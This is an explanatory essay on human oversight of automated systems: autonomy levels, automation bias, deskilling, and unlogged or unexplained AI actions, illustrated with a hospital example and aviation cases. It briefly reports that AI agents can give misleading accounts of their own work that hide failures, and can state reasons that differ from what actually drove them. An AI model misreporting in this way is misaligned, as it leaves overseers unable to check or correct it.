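# Unlogged Actions, Repeated Nudges and Unexplained Recommendations in Autonomous Systems

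## What people need from a system that acts or advises

Unlogged actions, repeated nudges and unexplained recommendations are three faults in how automated systems deal with the people who work alongside them. An action is unlogged when the system leaves no usable record of it. A system nudges repeatedly when it keeps giving someone much the same prompt. A recommendation is unexplained when the system gives no reason for it. Even a system that is always right can have these faults. For example, a correct change of dose still causes trouble for the next doctor if she cannot find out that it happened. The faults matter more because no system is always right, and people have difficulty noticing errors when they lack a record or a reason, or cannot think clearly.

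### Advice and action

An advisory system recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out. A car's navigation screen is advisory because the driver steers. An autonomous system carries out actions itself, with or without asking first, as a thermostat does when it switches on the boiler. Engineers have long used scales to grade the systems that fall between these two. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels of driving automation, to a five-level scale for AI agents. An AI agent is an autonomous system that works through many steps using software tools and is built on a language model, a program that produces text and commands.

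That five-level scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms once the user has opened a search engine. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and takes on some of the tasks. A consultant can comment on the work or pause it but may be unable to take it over. An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs permission, and an observer only watches. Because the agent is equally capable at every level, the paper treats autonomy as a design decision. It also distinguishes autonomy from power. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while one with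 many tools may keep stopping to ask the user.

Many current agents both advise and act, and a setting can determine which they do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents for scientists with three modes. In "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. In "approve", the default, it edits files in the user's project folders freely but needs approval to change anything elsewhere or submit a computing job. In "autopilot", it does not ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems. Most ask permission for each command or call, and a few ask only when an operation would leave a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer.

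A user's role can also change over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's programming agent would no longer, by default, ask users on several paid plans to approve each action. Instead, an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking, so a user can go from observing to approving within a session. The role can even change from one turn to the next. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, sorts every turn an agent takes into a tool call, a question, a refusal or an explanation.

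Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians would check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system would then work alone, calling a clinician only when its own rules require it. But about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. According to company data cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI had completed renewals for fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September. Even so, the state has approved three more pilots that could end with AI providing care plans and medication without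 human review, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

The software in such a plan can go from advisory to autonomous without being changed, if a doctor checks requests afterwards instead of beforehand. A doctor who checks beforehand needs reasons and enough quiet to weigh them, while one who checks afterwards can see only what the system recorded. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the related point that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, so the user has to pursue a goal and supervise the machine at once.

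### Three failures on one ward

A hospital might run a medication assistant that both acts autonomously and advises. It adjusts the doses of certain infusions by itself, within limits that doctors set. It also advises by issuing alerts when an order looks dangerous and recommending drugs for a doctor to prescribe.

At three in the morning, an AI assistant lowers a patient's infusion of blood thinner by a fifth because a blood test has come back high. It writes nothing in the chart. At eight, the day doctor reads the same test result, assumes nobody has responded, and also orders a cut of a fifth. The patient is now on 64% of the original dose, which nobody intended, because the doctor did not know what the assistant had done. An *unlogged action* is one that leaves no record from which the people who need to know can later establish what the system did, when, on whose authority and with what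 effect. The doctor's position is common among users of AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

Later that morning, a warning comes up that two of the patient's drugs can together raise his blood potassium. The doctor weighed this risk on the day he was admitted and ordered daily potassium tests. The warning has appeared with every order since, forty times so far. She closes it unread, as she would now close anything that came up in that box. A *repeated nudge* is a prompt that a system gives a person again although nothing relevant to the choice has changed, or one of a stream of prompts so frequent and similar that the person cannot consider each one separately. The doctor lacks an undisturbed decision, meaning the chance to decide with her attention on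 the matter and then have the answer stand. In behavioural economics, "nudge" has the narrower meaning of a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding any option or altering incentives much. The wider sense here includes alerts, suggestions and requests for approval, because repetition can wear down a person's attention or resistance.

An *unexplained recommendation* is advice given without reasons a person could use to judge whether it is right in the case at hand. Suppose an assistant recommends a different antibiotic, and the screen shows only a name, a dose and a button. The advice might be based on last night's laboratory culture, an old allergy entry or the hospital's price list. The doctor would accept it if it came from the culture, ask the patient if it came from the allergy entry, and probably refuse if it came from the price list, but she cannot tell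 which of them it came from.

Legal requirements for human oversight already depend on these needs being met. The European Union's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, stay alert to their own overreliance on it, and override or reverse what it does. Overseers cannot reverse a change of dose they don't know about, and it is hard to stay alert through forty identical warnings.

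### Cases near the line

Suppose the pump had shown the words "infusion lowered" for ten seconds at three in the morning, and the night nurse had read them. The action would still be unlogged, because the notice would have left no record for the person who needed to know, who came on duty five hours later. A record can inform both the people present and those who arrive later. Asking the assistant in the morning what it had done overnight would not be enough, because agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues note. An agent's self-report is some evidence, but it needs to be checked against an independent source.

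A single reminder about potassium when the doctor first signs the order is not a failure, because it informs a decision she is still making. A second reminder is also fine if the patient's kidney function has worsened in the meantime, since the count restarts whenever the facts change. Forty different warnings in one shift, all of them true, are a harder case. None repeats another, but the doctor may still dismiss the last one without reading it, as she might the fortieth potassium warning. Such a stream counts as a failure under the definition because the doctor loses the same thing she loses with repeated warnings. The definition can't be used to decide which warnings the hospital should drop, because that depends on how often each kind is right.

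An assistant's stated reason can be false about the patient or false about what led to the recommendation. The assistant might say that the patient is allergic to his present antibiotic when he is not. This mistake may be dangerous, but the doctor can catch it by asking the patient, so she does have grounds for judging the advice. Or the assistant might cite the allergy when it actually based the recommendation on the price list. Mitchell and colleagues count this among the known faults of AI agents, whose stated reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions. If the allergy is real and serious enough to rule the drug out, the doctor can still judge the advice on its merits. If she has no means of checking the stated reason, she is worse off than if she had been given none, because she wrongly believes she has grounds for judging the advice. Such advice belongs with unexplained recommendations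 even though it comes with an explanation.

### Misses, false alarms and trust

A warning system can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm about one that does not exist. How many misses and false alarms occur depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the problem is present. Suppose the medication assistant checks 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous. It catches nine in ten of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags one in twenty of the harmless ones.

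| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous order | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless order | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are right, or about one in four, although the detector is fairly good. Harmless orders are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones. In a unit where 200 orders in 1,000 are dangerous, the same assistant would give 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, so about four in five would be right. A doctor who changes wards should therefore treat its alerts differently.

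Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. On the first ward, a doctor who obeyed every alert would change 49 harmless orders, and one who dismissed every alert would let 18 dangerous ones through. A doctor who assumed that orders without alerts were safe would miss two more dangerous ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking and judgement, leads to overreliance. In their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and used "disuse" for the neglect of automation, which false alarms can cause.

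Overreliance and underreliance have both done damage outside hospitals. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Researchers study underreliance less, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm as overreliance.

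Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust, as when a nurse trusts a tool but has no time to set it up. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. On the first ward, that means checking an order when an alert appears rather than simply obeying the alert, and relying fairly heavily on the absence of an alert, which is wrong about once in 470 orders. It also means judging each of the system's functions separately. If the assistant's kidney warnings are nearly always right and its interaction warnings seldom are, a doctor who gives both the same middling trust will trust the first too little and the second too much. Lee and See call this a lack of functional specificity.

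Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are harder to measure than to define. They are different ideas, yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers test for them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people follow the advice. This count is misleading when the system is usually right, because people who always comply will score well without having judged anything, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. A stricter method is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and changes their mind. When the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system.

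*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used a before-and-after comparison of this kind with teams who answered quiz questions alongside two AI systems. On average the teams did well. They failed to follow correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice 1.7% of the time. They did worse in some situations. Overreliance rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. When one system backed a team's own wrong answer, teams rejected the other system's correct advice 64.5% of the time.

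## Automation bias: what it is and how strong it is

Estimates of how often automated advice leads people into error range from under 2%, for quiz teams who consulted two AI systems, to nearly 100%, for airline pilots who saw a false fire warning in a simulator. The tasks differed, and researchers also calculated the rate in different ways. Some divide the number of harmful decisions by all the decisions in an experiment. Others divide it by only the decisions made when the system was wrong, which gives a much higher figure for the same behaviour.

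### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

The term "automation bias" comes from research on airline cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it in *Automation Bias* (1998) for the errors people make when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers people who rely on the absence of a message from the machine as well as those who rely on its messages.

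A commission error is a wrong action that someone takes because the system advised it. On the ward with the medication assistant, the doctor would make one if she stopped a drug because of an interaction warning, even though the chart showed that the patient had stopped taking the other drug a week earlier. An omission error is a failure to deal with a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor would make one if she signed a dangerous order because it had produced no alert.

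Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) defines people as complacent if they detect fewer malfunctions when a machine runs a task than they would if they ran it by hand. Complacency often leads to omission errors. But automation bias can occur without complacency. For example, a doctor may read the chart carefully, find good reason to doubt a warning and obey it anyway.

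*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. People show weak bias when they follow a system without looking at evidence against it, and strong bias when they look at the evidence and follow the system anyway. Weak bias resembles complacency and may amount to negligence. Strong bias involves deference, which means giving the system's judgement more authority than one's own because it comes from the system.

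In both cases, a competent person making a reasonable effort must be able to find the contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made a mistake but not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the same test to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on some of the targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system. If the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people who comply out of prudence. Doctors in the United States who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, can be flagged as overprescribers, so they have reason to go along with a score they do not believe.

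### Pilots and students

Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early simulator study from 1992 in which Mosier and others presented pilots with an engine fire and an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of these pilots shut it down, although other instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

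In the 1998 study, 25 airline pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the study's famous false fire warning. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five indicators besides the alerting display would reveal an engine fire. In flight, the display announced a fire that did not exist, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

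So the pilots broke a rule they themselves held, which makes the result hard to attribute to ignorance. It is less clear whether they failed to look or looked and still deferred to the automation. Asking them what they had checked could not settle this, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. Nobody in the experiment flew without the automated aids, so we also don't know how many of the missed events the pilots would have missed anyway.

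Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed that gap in a 1999 study of students. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each sat at a screen divided into four parts. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge moved into the red. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

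The aid worked properly on 88 events, gave no prompt on six and gave a false instruction on six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. Skitka reports the totals, and the figure for unaided students on the six events with false instructions follows by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
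| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aided students missed 41% of the events on which the aid was silent, while unaided students missed 3%. Aided students also obeyed 65% of the aid's six false instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. They still did better overall, because the aid helped them handle eleven more ordinary events correctly and made them mishandle only about six of the twelve on which it failed. A student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88.

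On average the students underestimated the aid, thinking it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. They still followed it when it was wrong, so too much trust in the machine does not explain the errors very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, which fits Skitka's view that people save effort by letting the machine do the monitoring. The aid evidently did not free up effort for other work, since the students who had it did no better with the joystick than the unaided group and found the tasks just as hard.

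In a follow-up with 144 students, crews of two did no better than students flying alone. Half the crews had a co-pilot, who shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. Across all crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Psychologists have long known that people put in less effort when they share a task, and working with a co-pilot or an automated aid may have the same effect.

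### Is it a matter of divided attention?

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias by how people ration attention. A person with several things to do takes attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Each uneventful hour then seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, although someone who wasn't checking would not have noticed a small failure. On this account, experts are vulnerable too, and practice at the task does not solve the problem. In the cockpit experiments, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

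The account fits omission errors best, because people can miss a problem when they don't look at the gauge that shows it. It fits commission errors less well. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that Parasuraman and Manzey themselves found little evidence on whether people who obey a false instruction have neglected the contrary signs or have seen them and given them too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that the bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

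Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review of the medical literature, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even among people doing one task at a time, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting a heart trace. Divided attention therefore can't be the whole cause. Checking a computer's reading of a heart trace means reading the trace oneself, which is most of the work the computer was supposed to save. The effort of checking can lead people to neglect it, just as having a second task can.

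*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment closest to the medication assistant. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed on a simulated hospital system with correct advice, incorrect advice or none. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, and commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler cases. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. In the simpler cases, they could presumably have used that information well.

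The average effect across medicine is smaller. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers from healthcare and other fields and kept 74. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall. But wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors without advice got 20 cases in 100 wrong, doctors with wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. Goddard and colleagues found that trust in the system, confidence, experience with the task, workload and time pressure influenced how much people over-relied on the system.

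### Doctors with AI advice

Several recent experiments have recorded doctors' judgements before showing them the machine's answer, which makes strong bias easier to spot. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. This percentage matters because a common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Below that, the test may miss a mutation, which can lead to the wrong treatment. The experts judged every image first without help and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

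The AI brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But 38 of 560 aided estimates (7%) moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side after the AI gave a wrong figure. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, another 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Experts who crossed the line to agree with the AI therefore did more harm than good.

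The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Experts must have switched in a larger share of the cases where they started out right and the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the estimates without the AI, so some of the switches may reflect ordinary variation between two looks at the same picture.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on later judgements. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

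weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). People usually give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, though general practitioners in a study of cancer risk gave an AI's advice about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is reasonable if the adviser is as good as the person being advised and has reached its view independently, so moving towards the AI's estimate is not an error in itself. In a statistical model of the pathologists' answers, the AI's figure counted nearly as much as their own first estimate, and it counted for more under time pressure. Hurried experts did not switch to wrong answers more often, but the wrong answers they switched to were further from the truth.

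Among radiologists the effect looks much larger. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 of them 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category supposedly from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and separating the two would require a comparison group that got no suggestions. The experimenters also made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system that erred that often.

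Language models give advice in fluent prose instead of as a category or a number. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. Doctors do follow wrong advice in this form. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For a randomly assigned half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, and the other doctors scored 84.9%. Again, nobody worked without advice, so the difference measures the value of good advice over bad. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial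 intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial with a similar result and describes the same risk in psychological practice, where a wrong judgement may take much longer to discover.

The clearest case of strong bias may come from outside medicine. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), described by Jovchevski and colleagues, people played a game in which cooperating paid off only if the other player cooperated too. They first studied the other player's past choices and judged what that player would do. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert.

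### Annotators and programmers

Outside hospitals, much of the work of supervising AI is checking and correcting its output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some participants only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The requirement in effect penalised people for finding errors, since only those who found one had to do the extra work. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age and education. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

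An AI agent's output may be a finished piece of software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote directly into their file. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a club member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

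Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the automatic test, but in 23 of these the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not notice what was wrong.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they left it in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness also helped a little, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

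A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the contrast as a hint. It is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which every success draws attention away again.

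Unlike the 1999 student experiment, this one had no control group working without the agent. Defects are hard to find in any code, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so they would probably have missed some defects in a colleague's code too. The study is better evidence about how checking fails than about how much of the failure is due to automation.

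### What happens to skill

People who let a system do their work may become worse at it, and so worse at checking the system. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using AI to highlight adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

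Loss of skill may not explain all of the fall of six percentage points in three months, because the study was observational and the patients before and after were different people. Even when doctors in the later period used the AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was below the earlier rate without it. That suggests something besides skill had changed, perhaps the mix of patients or the pace of work. Separating these causes would take a trial that randomised doctors to use the AI or not, and then tested them all without it.

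The question has been studied longer in aviation, and the findings are more specific. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) described research by Casner, a NASA psychologist, which indicated that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need when something unexpected happens. In the simulator, pilots could still handle the controls fairly well even when they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map. If the same pattern holds in medicine, a doctor might stay skilled at handling a camera for years but get somewhat worse at interpreting its images.

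There is less evidence on programmers, though one user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Skill mattered in the experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Jovchevski and colleagues add that people who start their careers with such tools may never acquire the skill, which a comparison of the same people before and after they began using the tools would not detect.

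### When deferring pays

Going along with a system that is usually right may still be sensible, even if it occasionally leads to an error. The students with an unreliable aid outscored those without one, the pathologists' estimates improved, and most medical studies find that decision support helps.

Arithmetic gives the objection some support. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person who checks its answers corrects half of its ten errors. That gains five cases. But people who check also overturn some answers that were right. If the checker overturns 2% of them, she loses 1.8 cases and her accuracy is 93.2%. If she overturns 10%, she loses nine, and her accuracy is 86%, which is worse than if she had accepted everything unread. In general, with an aid that is right a share *a* of the time, a checker who corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its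 right answers ends up with an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Checking raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, where *a* is the aid's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the checker catches, and *f* is the share of its right answers that she overturns. If she catches half the errors of a 90% accurate aid, checking helps only if she overturns fewer than one right answer in 18, and with a 99% accurate aid the limit falls to one in 198. A reviewer who improves a mediocre system can therefore make a very good one less accurate, and many reviewers will start to do so as systems improve, even if they keep reviewing in the same way.

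The objection excuses some people in these experiments more than others, depending on what other information they had. It does little to excuse the students. Their map and gauges were never wrong, so checking an instruction against them would have given a student no reason to reject a correct one. The pilots had five other fire indicators and, by their own account, should have wanted confirmation. Dratsch's radiologists have a better defence. They had just seen the supposed AI read ten out of ten mammograms correctly, and mammograms are hard enough to read that a careful reader may well doubt her own judgment.

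The sum also counts all errors equally, though they are seldom equally harmful. Suppose that accepting one of the aid's errors does ten times as much harm as overturning a right answer, because it leads to a dangerous dose rather than a needless call to the pharmacist. If each needless call counts as 1 unit of harm, accepting everything lets ten errors through and does 100 units of harm. The checker with only 86% accuracy lets five errors through and makes nine needless calls, which do 59 units of harm (50 + 9). The hospital should therefore want her to check, even though she makes more mistakes than the aid.

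Checking an aid's answers becomes less useful as the checker loses skill. If a checker once caught half the errors of an aid that is right 90% of the time, but now catches only a fifth and still overturns 2% of its right answers, her accuracy drops from 93.2% to 90.2%. That is only 0.2 points better than the aid alone, so checking is hardly worth the effort. Every doctor in a department might be right to defer to the aid at the time, but after some years nobody there might be able to catch its errors.

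### Deference as a moral failure

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, particularly when it is clearly better than people at something they cannot check in a reasonable time. They object to strong bias, in which people follow a system despite having seen evidence that it is wrong. They argue that this damages the person's autonomy and breaches a duty to those affected by the decision.

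Their argument about autonomy starts with a radiologist whose system classifies a growth in a patient's lung as benign. He notices that the growth has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, and he knows that both are warning signs. He concludes that the growth is probably not benign, but he discharges the patient anyway because he regards the system as a better authority than himself. On one common view of autonomy, people govern themselves only if they act on beliefs that do not plainly conflict, and the radiologist has acted against his own conclusion.

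Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the argument does not cover a radiologist who is unsure of his own judgement, since he can follow a source he trusts more without being inconsistent. It may not cover a confident radiologist either. If he knows that the system is usually right when they disagree, he should become less confident that the growth is dangerous, and the conflict then disappears. For such cases, they argue instead that someone whose trust never changes, however often the system turns out to be wrong, has stopped exercising the capacity to revise beliefs. They add that staff who have to justify in writing every disagreement with a system, but never an agreement, may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

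The argument about duty is stronger. Societies keep a person involved in life-and-death decisions so that somebody will weigh the reasons that bear on the individual concerned. Suppose a patient's family asks the radiologist why he sent their father home, and he answers that there were warning signs but the system is generally reliable. He has told them very little about their father. Jovchevski and colleagues find this more troubling than the same error by a machine openly given the authority to decide, because the radiologist was there to treat the system's output as possibly mistaken.

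Patients might reply that they care more about surviving than about whether someone deliberated properly over their case. If a radiologist's independent judgement is 86% accurate and the machine alone is 90% accurate, four more patients in every hundred would get a wrong diagnosis under a duty to judge independently, and someone would have to justify that to them. Jovchevski and colleagues leave room for an answer, since they allow a person to follow the system after reflecting on the case. If a radiologist explains that the system has done better than he has on similar growths in similar patients, he has given a reason for following it that concerns the patient.

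In another of their examples, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is likely to repay. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes, but he defers to it because it has generally served him well. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he has a specific reason to distrust the system about this applicant and relies on its overall record instead.

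## Actions that leave no usable record

The loan officer had grounds to doubt the system about one applicant because he knew where it was weak. People mostly learn a system's weaknesses by comparing what it did with how things turned out, which requires a record of its actions.

### Five kinds of missing record

A system can leave people without a usable record in five ways. The table shows how each might happen on the ward when the medication assistant lowers a dose at night.

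| Fault | On the ward | The doctor's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No record exists | The assistant writes nothing in the chart | She does not know the dose changed |
| The record does not identify who acted | The change appears under the night nurse's login | She thinks a nurse made the decision |
| The only record is the system's self-report | The assistant writes "dose lowered", and the pump keeps no log | She cannot tell whether the dose really changed |
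| Nobody reads the record | The pump logs the change in a file that staff open only after a complaint | She could find out but has no reason to look |
| The affected person cannot get the record | The manufacturer holds the log | She cannot answer the family's questions |

Fixing one of these faults can leave another. If the hospital makes the assistant log every change, and the entries go in under the nurse's login, the doctor will no longer cut the dose twice by accident, but she will believe that a colleague looked at the patient and chose the lower dose. Whether a record is usable also depends on who needs it, since the manufacturer's engineers may be able to read a log that doesn't help the family.

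### An action recorded but never announced

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX involved a different fault. Boeing had fitted the airliner with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. When it acted, the crew could see and hear a wheel turning beside them, but they received no message identifying what was turning it. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way the following March, killing 157.

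The Lion Air aircraft's flight data recorder stored the automatic commands separately from the pilots' own, so investigators could see what had moved the nose. Boeing described MCAS to airlines within two weeks of the first crash. The crew, however, had needed a warning within seconds. The pump on the ward, by contrast, gave notice of the change in a ten-second message but kept no record of it.

A record was also missing in the Lion Air case, though people were responsible for that. The aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the evening before, and that evening's crew regained control by switching off the electric trim. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the maintenance log entry by that crew's captain mentioned neither the switch-off nor the continuous stall warning. The engineers and the next crew therefore did not know about them.

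### Who changed the accounts?

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. Subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to count their cash at the end of each trading period and accept the system's figures before they could open for the next one. If Horizon showed more money than they had, they paid the difference, at once or over time. They could dispute a figure by calling a helpline but could not record the dispute on Horizon.

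The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that bugs had produced illusory gains and losses in branch accounts, and that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) says that some people had to repay small sums they did not owe, and others went to prison.

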